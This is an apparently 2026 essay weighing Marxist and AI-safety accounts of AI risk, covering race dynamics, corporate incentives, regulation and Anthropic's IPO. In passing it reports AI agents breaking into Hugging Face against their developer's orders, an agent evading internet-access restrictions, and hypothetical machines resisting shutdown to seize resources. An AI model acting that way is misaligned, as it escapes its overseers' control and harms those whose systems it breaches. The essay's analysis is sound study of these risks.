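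Alexander objects to Chiang's argument that superintelligence must be imaginary since it resembles a company. He compares this to concluding that black holes are imaginary because somebody called the Pentagon's budget a black hole. He thinks Chiang's mistake is worse, because companies and superintelligences really would have something in common. Fusion power plants would also have a lot in common with stars, but nobody infers that engineers can never build a fusion plant.

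Alexander, a psychiatrist, also distrusts the claim that Silicon Valley is projecting its own faults onto machines. In his example, a woman says that her husband hates their children, and amateurs suggest that she is the one who hates them, then are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusive. Anyone can explain any belief as projection. Alexander jokes that physicists must have invented black holes because star physicists suck up the money that should go to the humanities.

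His last point is that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he believes was then living in Chicago, developed the theory before Silicon Valley took an interest. If the people who first had the fear weren't technology billionaires, it can't be a projection of how such billionaires behave.

Alexander is right about the logic, but he doesn't say why anyone should think the danger is real. When a reader complained about this, Alexander said he would answer Chiang's argument about AI itself once Chiang made one. As the reader pointed out, Chiang had made one when he wrote that superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could equally well imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems.

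Other readers on Slate Star Codex replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, we would need some reason to believe that most of them are safe. Even the mathematician might be dangerous. A machine whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computing power, so it would have a reason to take resources from people and to stop anyone from switching it off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. The argument is serious, but it assumes that the machine pursues its goal without limit, and Chiang could fairly ask why anyone would build one like that.

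Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point, because Chiang was really writing about capitalism and only using AI to illustrate it. They were half right, since Chiang also says that the fears about AI don't reflect a real threat. One reader combined the worries about capitalism and AI, arguing that the organisations most likely to build a self-improving AI are companies that want money above all, so making society less devoted to money is part of making AI safe. Couldry would make a similar argument eight years later.

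Chiang's comparison may even count against him. He writes that society has "failed to teach corporations a sense of ethics". Companies are slow, and they consist of people who can object. If society can't make them behave, there is little reason to expect it to do better with an AI system that is faster and has no people in it.

### What companies can't do

Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the AI safety field, disputes the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He asks which of the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous are also found in companies.

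A company is superhuman at work that many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have picked its best employee to play and would probably still have lost to the world champion. In Yudkowsky's view, business strategy is more like Go than like designing airliners, which is why companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee. They can't think faster by hiring more people or redesign the brains of the people they have. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* makes a similar point using Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves even that term for systems much more powerful than any existing group of people.

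Yudkowsky also thinks people restrain companies from inside and outside. Tobacco companies have behaved psychopathically, but their employees would balk at a plan that killed everyone, themselves included. An executive who had a rival murdered would risk prison, while the company would get much of the benefit. And every company faces other companies, governments and a public that think as fast as it does.

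A superintelligence might not have these limits. It could copy itself, and the copies could cooperate perfectly. It could also turn a small lead into a large one: if it thought a hundred times as fast as people do, a two-month lead would equal nearly seventeen years of human thought. Yudkowsky therefore calls it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or very unlikely.

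Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be no worse than a large company. It also helps with a problem for his own side. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, conceded in a post that one argument for AI risk "also appears to apply to human groups such as corporations". Companies are in some ways superhuman and have goals of their own, yet they haven't wiped anyone out, so an argument that condemned every such system would prove too much. A reader replied by linking to Yudkowsky's page. If he is right, the danger comes from the size of the gap in ability, and someone has to show that AI will open a large enough gap.

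Yudkowsky's argument doesn't answer people whose complaint is about companies. A company can do harm without outthinking anyone, as tobacco companies did by selling cigarettes for decades. A Marxist would also doubt that governments and public opinion restrain companies as independently as Yudkowsky supposes, since companies spend heavily to influence both. Employees can restrain a company from inside by refusing to go along, but this restraint weakens as companies replace them with AI.

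One item on Yudkowsky's list is a motive rather than an ability. He says that a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, would be motivated to kill everyone in its way, unlike most companies. This is true by his definition, and whether developers will build an AI like this is part of the dispute. The agents that broke into Hugging Face don't fit the description very well. Pachocki says they kept to a boundary against manipulating people, but did other things that were outside the scope of their task and contrary to the values OpenAI had taught them.

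Some people on LessWrong disagreed with Yudkowsky's side on different grounds. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* counts a company's computers as part of the company and argues that organisations do have intelligence and a great deal of power to reach their goals. This argument looks stronger now than it once did, because Anthropic's staff and models work together to produce the next model, making that company and its AI parts of the same self-improving system.

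Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observes in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation* that people who compare AGI to corporations tend to disagree along political lines about what follows. Some conclude that society should control corporations much more tightly or destroy them. But one could just as well accept every point of resemblance and conclude that both companies and AI need much tighter control.

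### Disobedient machines and bad owners

Much of the argument depends on whether a capable system with the wrong goals would be dangerous no matter who owned it. People who debate this often misunderstand each other because they use "misalignment" in two senses.

An AI system can cause harm by failing to do what its owner wants, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, or by doing exactly what its owner wants when the owner wants the wrong thing. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders give an example of the second kind in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026). An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could use the same software to give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick makes a similar argument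 about politics in *Extinction-level capitalism*. He thinks AI could gradually erode democracy by concentrating capital, without any malfunction or malicious user.

Marx's ideas describe the problem of a bad owner well. Walter (2026), in *The problem is not AI*, quotes a passage from *Capital* about the Luddites, English workers who smashed machines. Marx says that workers needed time and experience to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital". This distinction fits the case of the doctor's assistant but not the break-in, because power looms didn't act against their owners' orders. The economist Max Kasy also overlooks cases like the break-in when he says that conflicts over AI are between groups of people and not between humans and machines. His claim would hold if AI systems always did what some group of people wanted, but in the break-in the system did something its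 owner had forbidden.

Pachocki's post suggests why a change of owner wouldn't make an AI model obedient. He describes two ways of training a model to behave. In one, developers have its actions graded, usually by another AI, against a written set of principles. This works well on average but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. In the other, developers train the model on text that encourages a good character. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult tasks, it can learn to use decent-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Neither weakness depends on who owns the developer, so a university or a ministry that used the same methods would face both.

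Akrawi argues in Links that the core of the problem lies in ownership and competition, "not in any lack of knowledge of the risks". He is right that the companies know about the risks, but they can know that a risk exists without knowing how to remove it. An owner with no competitors would have the same problem because, according to Pachocki, nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models will carry what they have learned into new situations.

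The owner still matters, because the owner chooses the methods, pays for the testing and decides when to stop. If a hurried owner had a 10 per cent chance of building a dangerous system and an unhurried one had a 4 per cent chance, changing the owner would remove more than half of the risk. But a dangerous system built by the unhurried owner would be just as dangerous. AI safety researchers mostly work on the remaining 4 per cent, while Marxists mostly talk about the 6 that a change of owner would remove, and both groups tend to treat their share as the whole. Savage Minds' *AI as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* locates the core of the problem in ownership and competition, as Akrawi does, but it also makes the weaker claim that these make loss of control "more likely". Most AI safety researchers could agree with the weaker claim, since they worry about race dynamics themselves. They might well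 ask whether a public owner would be any less hurried.

Pachocki distinguishes between goal alignment, in which a system tries to do what it has been asked, and value alignment, in which it holds to good principles even when its instructions are unclear or conflicting. A system with firm enough values might refuse to help a bad owner, so alignment research could in principle help with misaligned owners as well as misaligned AI. But someone has to choose those values, and at present the company developing the system does.

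### Attempts to join the two concerns

The journalist Garrison Lovely tried to persuade socialists to take the technical danger seriously in his Jacobin cover story *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). He opens with powerful people who don't seem to mind human extinction. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called efforts to prevent it "speciesist", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton said people should not resist being succeeded by AI.

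Lovely then connects the danger to ownership. A machine that could do any job would be the ideal worker for capitalists, because it would have no wages and no union. By the time an AI was dangerous, it would probably be the most valuable thing in the world, so it would be harder to unplug than people often suggest. Lovely thinks it might be easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange. This is probably the best argument anyone has made for combining concerns about AI and capitalism, because the machine might resist being switched off and its owner would lose billions of dollars by switching it off.

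He was less impressed by friends on the left who told him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. He found this "not exactly reassuring", because if the misaligned system we already have does so much harm, a more capable one would probably do more.

AI safety readers received Lovely's Jacobin cover story warmly. One commenter on his LessWrong post, *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, called the story by far the strongest case they had seen anyone make to leftists for taking the problem seriously. When Lovely posted about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, most of the disagreement was over his line that the conflict is "capitalism versus humanity". One reader pointed out that the Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, spent a larger share of its income on research in 1980 than the United States did, and had disasters such as Chernobyl. The reader added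 that the Chinese state sets many of the country's priorities for AI.

Another reader thought capitalism did make a difference, because AI needs enormous numbers of computers and under capitalism the people who buy them expect to profit from owning them. Officials who spent a fifth of national income on computers would gain little personally. The reader mostly saw this as a point in capitalism's favour, but it closely resembles the Manifesto's claim that owners must constantly revolutionise production. The first reader agreed that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but not enough to make the economic system the best place to intervene.

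Lovely answered that a company mainly wants profit, while a government also has to think about stability and popular support, so a government is more likely to bear the cost of preventing a disaster. He admitted that the philosopher David Chalmers had told him socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build such machines. The Soviet examples show that abolishing private ownership doesn't guarantee caution, though it could still make a difference.

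One commenter also questioned whether AI systems are ruthless at all, saying that language models seemed to accept correction more or less by default. This view was reasonable in early 2024, but it needs more defence after the break-in at Hugging Face. Still, a model can break rules without being ruthless about everything.

Direct discussion of Marxism is scarce on both forums. People there argue about corporations, markets and the Soviet Union, but they rarely mention productive forces, fettering or surplus value, and the replies to Chiang and Lovely don't engage with Marx's theory of history. The neglect seems to have been mutual, at least until 2026. One admirer of Lovely's story was baffled that Marxists weren't studying AI closely, since it threatens workers so directly. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* offers one possible reason for the Marxists' neglect. It complains, much as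 Saito does, that socialists treat technology as neutral, and it extends the complaint to language models. Socialists who see AI as neutral have little reason to ask whether it will obey its new owners.

Schneier and Sanders, who aren't Marxists, try to separate fears about AI from fears about capitalism. They quote Chiang's later remark that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism", and warn that it is easy to confuse the two. They count it as a technological problem when an AI mixes up facts or falls for a stupid trick, but as a question of incentives under capitalism who pays for its electricity and whether publishers get paid for their work. As evidence that other incentives are possible, they cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data, using existing public computers and hydropower.

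Schneier and Sanders distinguish technological problems from problems with incentives, but the two overlap. They count flattery as a technological problem because models tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. But they also say that developers choose to train models this way because it pleases users, which sounds like a problem with incentives. A company could therefore have a commercial reason to leave a technical fault unfixed, and Schneier and Sanders do accept that capitalism steers technology.

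Schneier and Sanders want companies to pay for the energy they use and the environmental damage they cause, and to have a legal duty to people other than their majority shareholders. They also want higher taxes and stronger antitrust enforcement. They oppose pausing research or slowing AI down, and would rather steer it towards the public benefit. In an essay published in August 2026, the month after the break-in at Hugging Face, they say that AI systems have become better at staying within their guardrails. That may be true on average, and Pachocki says something similar about OpenAI's newest model, but a more capable system can do more damage when it fails, even if it fails more rarely. Schneier and Sanders don't discuss loss of control, which is the main reason AI safety researchers give for slowing down.

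## Does competition for profit prevent safe development?

Coxon and Marks both described companies that press on although many people inside them are frightened. Marx tried to explain something similar about factory owners, who shortened their workers' lives whether or not they were cruel. He writes in *Capital Volume One* that this depended on competition, not on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist".

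Marx's argument starts with a master spinner who has a capital of £10,000 and makes £2,000 a year on it. He can spend the £2,000 on himself or put it back into the mill. If he spends it each year, he still has £10,000, while a rival who earns the same rate of profit and reinvests all of it has £12,000 after one year and more than £20,000 after four. New machinery keeps raising the capital a mill needs to stay in business, so the first spinner eventually can't match his rival's prices. Marx writes that competition therefore compels a capitalist, whatever his temperament, to "keep constantly extending his capital, in order to preserve it".

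This is a claim about growth. It becomes a claim about danger only if precautions cost money or time that a less careful rival saves, as they did in the mills. Marx compares the mill owners to people in a stock-market swindle, who all know that the crash must come but hope it will fall on a neighbour. He says the motto of every capitalist and every capitalist nation is "Après moi le déluge!" (after me, the flood), and concludes that capital is reckless of workers' health "unless under compulsion from society".

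Marx traces the stricter Factory Act of 1844 partly to some manufacturers who had obeyed the 1833 Act and complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of rivals who broke it. He gives most of the credit to decades of struggle by workers. Still, in his own example, a capitalist state reduced a harm that competition had made worse, and did so without abolishing private ownership.

Mill owners usually escaped the harm they did, but human extinction would kill the owners of AI companies along with everyone else. Marx's argument therefore doesn't explain why people would take a risk that they share.

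### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition in AI development mathematically, without reference to capitalism. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

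A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to its own risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

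s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It rises to 80 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams that are half as hostile to each other. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because skill then helps a team more than cutting corners does.

The researchers proved, to their own surprise, that the race usually becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with full enmity.

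| | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If both teams' capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With full enmity, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could profitably cut its own safety and overtake it.

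The model doesn't include profit, but e can represent the profit motive. A company that cares only about its own profits gets nothing if a rival takes the whole market and nothing if there is a disaster, so its e is 1. A person who works there would much rather see the rival succeed than die, so her e is close to 0. This difference is one fairly exact way to understand Marx's claim that the capitalist acts as "personified capital". If companies behave as though e were 1 while nearly everyone in them would choose something close to 0, then the way we own AI is making it more dangerous.

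Under these assumptions, common ownership would also lead every team to take full precautions, because people who owned equal shares of every team wouldn't care which one won. But the model gives the same result whether the owner is a whole nation or one very rich monopolist.

Armstrong and colleagues' simplified model assumes a single race with a single winner, teams that can't make binding agreements, and precautions that always slow a team down. So far, no company has won the AI market permanently. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Companies have less reason to take risks to be first when the second-placed company still makes money. Recursive self-improvement could produce a permanent winner, though, if the first company to achieve it pulled ahead for good.

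### Is it capitalism or any competition?

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, argues that races like this happen almost everywhere. Competitors can get ahead by giving up something they value. Those that do so prosper, and the others have to follow or fail. In the end nobody has an advantage, and they have all lost what they gave up.

One of Alexander's examples could have come from *Capital*. A sweatshop owner would like to pay his workers more, but that would raise his prices and his rivals would ruin him. Alexander admits that he knows very little about Marx, but he believes Marx understood this point very well and that reducing him to "capitalists are greedy" does him an injustice. Capitalism is only one of Alexander's fourteen examples, which also include arms races, cancer cells, and rats on an island that have to give up art because rats that only look for food outbreed them.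 If he is right, abolishing private ownership would end only one of these forms of harmful competition.

A Marxist can answer that Alexander mistakes the habits of one kind of society for a law of nature. Unlike cancer cells, the owners and workers in an industry can sometimes agree to change the rules they compete under. This reply is convincing about sweatshops but less convincing about arms races, since kings and city-states had those long before there were factories.

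Alexander also explains why competition often does people good. A coffee plantation can't let its coffee get too bad, because customers would stop buying it. But this protection lasts only while customers can see what they are getting. If a new pesticide raises the harvest and slowly poisons them without their knowing, competition pushes every plantation to use it.

He hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values and permanently ends harmful competition. This is a strange remedy for anyone worried about a race, because whoever wants to build it has to do so before anyone else builds a worse one, and that reasoning makes teams skimp on safety.

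Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and suggests that niceness could win if they were only 95 per cent selfish.

### Two developers and a prize of 100

An example with invented numbers can separate these causes and test Nintil's claim. Two developers share a prize of 100, which a catastrophe would destroy. Each can be careful or fast.

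| | Shares of the prize | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 2% | 49 each |
| One fast, one careful | 80 and 20 | 12% | 70.4 and 17.6 |
| Both fast | 50 each | 22% | 39 each |

If the other developer is careful, a developer gets 70.4 by going fast and 49 by being careful. If the other goes fast, it gets 39 by going fast and 17.6 by being careful. Going fast is better by 21.4 in both cases, so both developers go fast and get 39 each, when they could have had 49 each if both had been careful. AI safety researchers call this pressure race dynamics.

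If one private owner had the whole prize to himself, care would give him a payoff of 98 and speed 78, so he would be careful even if he wanted only money. By contrast, two rival states with the payoffs in the table would race even if they wanted military power and nobody in either state made a profit.

A fine of more than 21.4 for going fast would stop the race if an authority could detect speed and make both developers pay in advance. If the authority could collect the fine only when no catastrophe had happened, the fine would have to be above 27.4, because a developer cares less about a fine it might never pay.

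But a single owner isn't always safe. If care costs him 25, he gets 73 from care and still gets 78 from speed, so he goes fast. Suppose a catastrophe would also cost the rest of the world 1,000. If he had to count this loss, care would be worth 73 − 20 = 53 to him and speed would be worth 78 − 220 = −142, so he would be careful again. He is reckless even without a rival because most of the harm is an externality.

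Rivalry between companies and harm to outsiders can each create danger without the other. Writers who blame capitalism for dangerous AI usually mean both, but a remedy for one may do nothing about the other. If all the AI companies merged, the race between them would end, but the merged company would still have no reason to consider the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

Making developers count outside losses would deal with both problems. In the table, a developer that goes fast always adds 10 percentage points to the risk, so it would give up speed if it had to bear an outside loss of more than 214. But a company worth 100 can't pay damages of 1,000.

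Nintil's claim is more plausible than one might expect. A developer that gives outsiders' losses 5 per cent of the weight of its own would count the outside loss of 1,000 as 50 and keep racing. It would stop if the outside loss exceeded about 4,300, which is 43 times the prize. The death of everyone on Earth is surely a greater loss than that, so even a little concern for outsiders should be enough to make the developer stop.

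The illustration assumes that each developer adds the same amount of risk, but many developers don't believe this. Marks said that they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. A developer who believes this expects a worse company to win if she slows down. Even a perfectly unselfish person who worries about the risks could race for that reason, which has little to do with profit.

### Would socialist states race?

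A Marxist can accept that rival states would race and reply that their rivalry also comes from capitalism. Marx attributed the motto "After me, the flood" to capitalist nations as well as to capitalists. In 1916 Lenin argued in *Imperialism* that the great powers fight over markets, raw materials and places to invest on behalf of their monopolies at home. If this is right, a race between the United States and China is competition for profit on a larger scale, and socialist states would have no reason to race.

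In *Anthropic's record IPO* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026), Evan Blake applies this view to AI and calls Anthropic the industry's most outspoken advocate of cutting China off from advanced chips. A company that wants this has a commercial interest as well as a patriotic one, since some of its cheaper competitors are Chinese. So it is quite plausible that business makes the rivalry between the US and China worse.

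The claim that there would be no rivalry without capitalism is harder to defend. The Soviet Union and China had both abolished most private ownership of industry, and in the 1950s they were allies. In 1959 the Soviet leaders stopped helping China to build an atomic bomb. China built one anyway and tested it in 1964, and in 1969 Soviet and Chinese soldiers killed each other on the Ussuri River. Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, and China invaded Vietnam a few weeks later. All of these governments called themselves communist, and none of them was seeking places to invest private capital. The dispute over the bomb closely resembles the situation with frontier AI, because one socialist state kept a dangerous technology from another and so gave it a reason to develop its own.

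Many Marxists, especially Trotskyists, would answer that these countries weren't really socialist because officials, not workers, ran them. Trotsky was already attacking the Soviet bureaucracy in the 1930s, so this argument wasn't invented to save the theory. But if no large state has ever been socialist, there is no evidence that socialist states would get along.

Another answer is that these states had to arm themselves in a world full of capitalist enemies. This partly explains why China wanted a bomb, but not why it fought the Soviet Union on the Ussuri, since a common enemy should have kept the two countries together. They had fallen out over borders, security and who should lead the communist movement, and changing who owns the factories doesn't settle any of these disputes.

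A single socialist society covering the whole world would have no foreign rival. But neither would a capitalist world government.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

A company gives up little by calling for everyone to slow down, so the companies' behaviour in 2026 is easy to misread. In the illustration, each developer gets 49 if both are careful and 39 if both are fast. A company that cared only about money would therefore welcome an industry-wide slowdown, just as the law-abiding mill owners wanted Parliament to deal with their rivals. A company that slows down alone loses money, so that choice is better evidence of what it will give up for safety.

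Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February it dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model's result when capabilities are public, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. It is probably the year's best single piece of evidence for Marx's claim, because the people who dropped the pledge had started the company out of concern about AI.

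In June, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. It said that its peers around the world would have to agree to this and that someone would have to enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

Amodei was more urgent in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He wanted AI to improve more slowly but did not call for it to stop.

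Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported a deliberate pace but warned against leaving oversight to a few companies, as The Indian Express reports. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* also lists the heads of DeepMind and xAI as supporters.

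Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused. He said that companies already have strong incentives to make AI safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. He called the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us". He has a point. Meta would lose customers if its agent deleted their files or emptied their bank accounts, and in such cases a company can be careful without anyone else's agreement. But customers can't see a small chance of a catastrophe in some later model, so they can't reward Meta for removing it.

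Trump refused for another reason. He was worried about China, so his refusal is evidence that states race each other, but not much evidence about the profit motive. He telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told the audience over the speakerphone that "whoever wins AI wins". Huang thought that a company should slow down if it believed its own systems were becoming uncontrollable. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called part of the AI safety movement "Marxism-Leninism for the algorithmic age", although some Marxists regard it as capitalist ideology.

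After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI slowed its scaling, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightened its controls, without waiting for its competitors. This counts against the strongest version of Marx's claim, that no company can stop unless the others do. But the pause was short. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

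Later in September OpenAI paused again, after an agent in training got around its restrictions on internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI gave up revenue by holding back a finished model, which a company subject to Marx's coercive laws of competition would have been tempted to release.

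But this danger could also harm the owner quickly. OpenAI had just faced a public scandal over the break-in, and it could expect lawsuits and lost customers if a product it was selling did something similar. Its pauses show that a company will stop when an incident has alarmed it and another could soon hurt its business. Nobody has yet seen a company give up its competitive position for months because of a danger that hasn't yet appeared.

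### Anthropic goes public

In the risk disclosures required before it listed its shares on 19 November, Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic released nothing for six months while its rivals carried on, it would have only older models to sell, and models that old now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue. If every company stopped at the same time, Anthropic's existing models would still be among the newest on the market, which illustrates why companies prefer to slow down together.

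Anthropic would also still have to pay its suppliers. Since late 2025 it has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, whatever happens to the business. Yeni Şafak calculates that this is nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2026. At the rate of the third quarter, when Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, it would be about six years.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. He also concludes that Anthropic will let evaluators in on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If so, Anthropic has described to its investors roughly the same competitive pressure that Marx's spinner faced.

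Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later sue them for failing to disclose one. Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert on share offerings who says that long lists are common. The warning about slower progress may therefore be partly a legal precaution, though the figures for revenue and contracts don't depend on wording.

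But Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to thezvi. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that it expected about $105 billion more from the public offering and a private sale of shares. Together these sums would cover more than half of the $417 billion. A company with that much money could stop development for quite a while and survive. It would lose its place at the frontier, which Amodei may want as much for safety as for profit.

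Blake, writing for the World Socialist Web Site, sees Anthropic's listing as a bet by Wall Street on American dominance in AI "regardless of the consequences". But the new shareholders have little control over the company, and they could not vote Amodei out if he decided to slow down. According to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a trust meant to protect the company's mission can elect or remove most of the board. thezvi thinks that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that promise to weigh the public good against the interests of shareholders.

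They could sell their shares, however. More than 3,000 employees are now multimillionaires on paper, and on the second day of trading the price fell to within five cents of what the first buyers had paid. A slowdown that halved the price would cost those employees a great deal, and some would leave for a rival. The private sale also creates pressure against slowing down. Seven technology companies bought $26 billion of shares, mostly without votes, and several of them sell Anthropic chips and computing power, which it would need less of if it slowed down. In Marx's account, such pressure comes from the market without anyone having to give an order, and it affects even owners who have complete control of their firms.

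This makes Anthropic an unusually good test of his claim. Its founders say they are afraid of what they are building, they control the votes, and their company has more cash than almost any other that has had to choose whether to slow down. If they still can't slow down alone, it will be hard to attribute that to their character.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He added that the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He didn't mention waiting for competitors to do the same, but thezvi reads the prospectus as making that a condition. In October, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but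 the finding mostly covers the months before Amodei called for a slower pace, so it can't show whether he has kept his word. The promise and the prospectus will conflict the first time OpenAI releases a much better model while Anthropic still has doubts about the safety of its own.

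## Can governments make privately owned AI safe?

If companies won't slow down alone, a government could make them all slow down together, as the fine did in the example with two developers. Many Marxists doubt that a government would do this for long. They argue that the state under capitalism serves business owners, or at least depends on them, so it will protect AI companies whenever safety becomes expensive. These two views of the state lead to different expectations about AI law.

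### Control or dependence?

The political theorist Ralph Miliband is most often associated with the theory of direct control. In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), he described the Marxist view that the class which owns the means of production can "use the state as its instrument" (quoted in World Socialist Movement's *Book Review*). Evidence for this view includes lobbying, campaign donations, and executives who take government jobs. If this view is right, large AI companies should get the rules they want and defeat the ones they oppose.

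*State Power and Class Interests* (Miliband, 1983) distinguishes a state that acts on behalf of the ruling class from one that acts at its behest. Miliband describes the state and capital as partners with separate concerns, and says the state need not be the junior partner. Rulers want to keep power and believe in a national interest, which they usually identify with healthy businesses, so they will tax and regulate capitalists despite their complaints. His starkest example of the state's independence is nuclear war, which governments would start "without reference to anybody else".

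In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, a 1977 essay that Jacobin reprinted in 2020, the sociologist Fred Block argues that governments depend on private investment for tax revenue and to keep voters employed. Capitalists therefore don't have to know what capitalism needs in order to survive, and Block thinks they generally don't, though they understand their own profits. He describes lobbying as only "the icing on the cake of class rule".

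Block describes what happens when a left-wing government is elected and attempts major reforms. Speculators expect inflation, so they sell the currency. If the government presses on, money leaves the country, and the government responds by controlling prices, imports and currency exchange. Owners then stop investing because they can no longer count on a profit. Unemployment rises and the government falls, although each investor was only looking after his own money.

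Investors lose this veto during major wars, deep depressions and post-war reconstruction. Franklin Roosevelt could take the United States off the gold standard in 1933 because the economy had already collapsed and investors had nowhere safer to put their money.

If Block is right, governments will avoid strict AI rules during a boom, even if no executive asks them to. By Roberts's figures, nearly all recent American growth has come from technology investment, so stopping the largest training runs would risk a recession. Share prices fell on 5 November partly because Democratic election victories had made pauses on data-centre construction more likely, which is the kind of reaction Block describes.

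His theory also implies that if the boom collapsed, investors would have less to threaten the government with, and strict AI laws might become easier to pass. But voters would want jobs, and the government might try to create them by subsidising data centres.

Neither Miliband nor Block rules out effective safety laws. Block thinks governments sometimes protect capitalism from individual capitalists, usually after workers have forced them to act. Human extinction would end capitalism, so a state that looks after capital's long-term interests has a reason to prevent it.

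### What the Factory Acts achieved

Marx's own example of successful regulation is the English Factory Acts, whose history he tells at length in *Capital*. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money for officials to enforce them, and owners ignored them. The 1833 Act was the first to have much effect. It covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills, and inspectors reported on whether owners obeyed it.

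| Act | Main limits on the working day | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | 8 hours for children of 9 to 13, 12 hours for those of 13 to 18, no night work for either | Owners moved workers in and out in relays, so inspectors couldn't count their hours |
| 1844 | 12 hours for women too, and 6½ or sometimes 7 for children under 13 | Twelve hours became the general rule in the mills |
| 1847 | 10 hours for women and young people from May 1848 | Owners revived the relays and won in court |
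| 1850 | 10½ hours on weekdays and 7½ on Saturdays for women and young people, all between 6 am and 6 pm | The relays ended, and an Act of 1853 closed a loophole for children |

The law didn't limit working hours for men over 18, but most mills couldn't run without women and children, so the men's day became shorter too.

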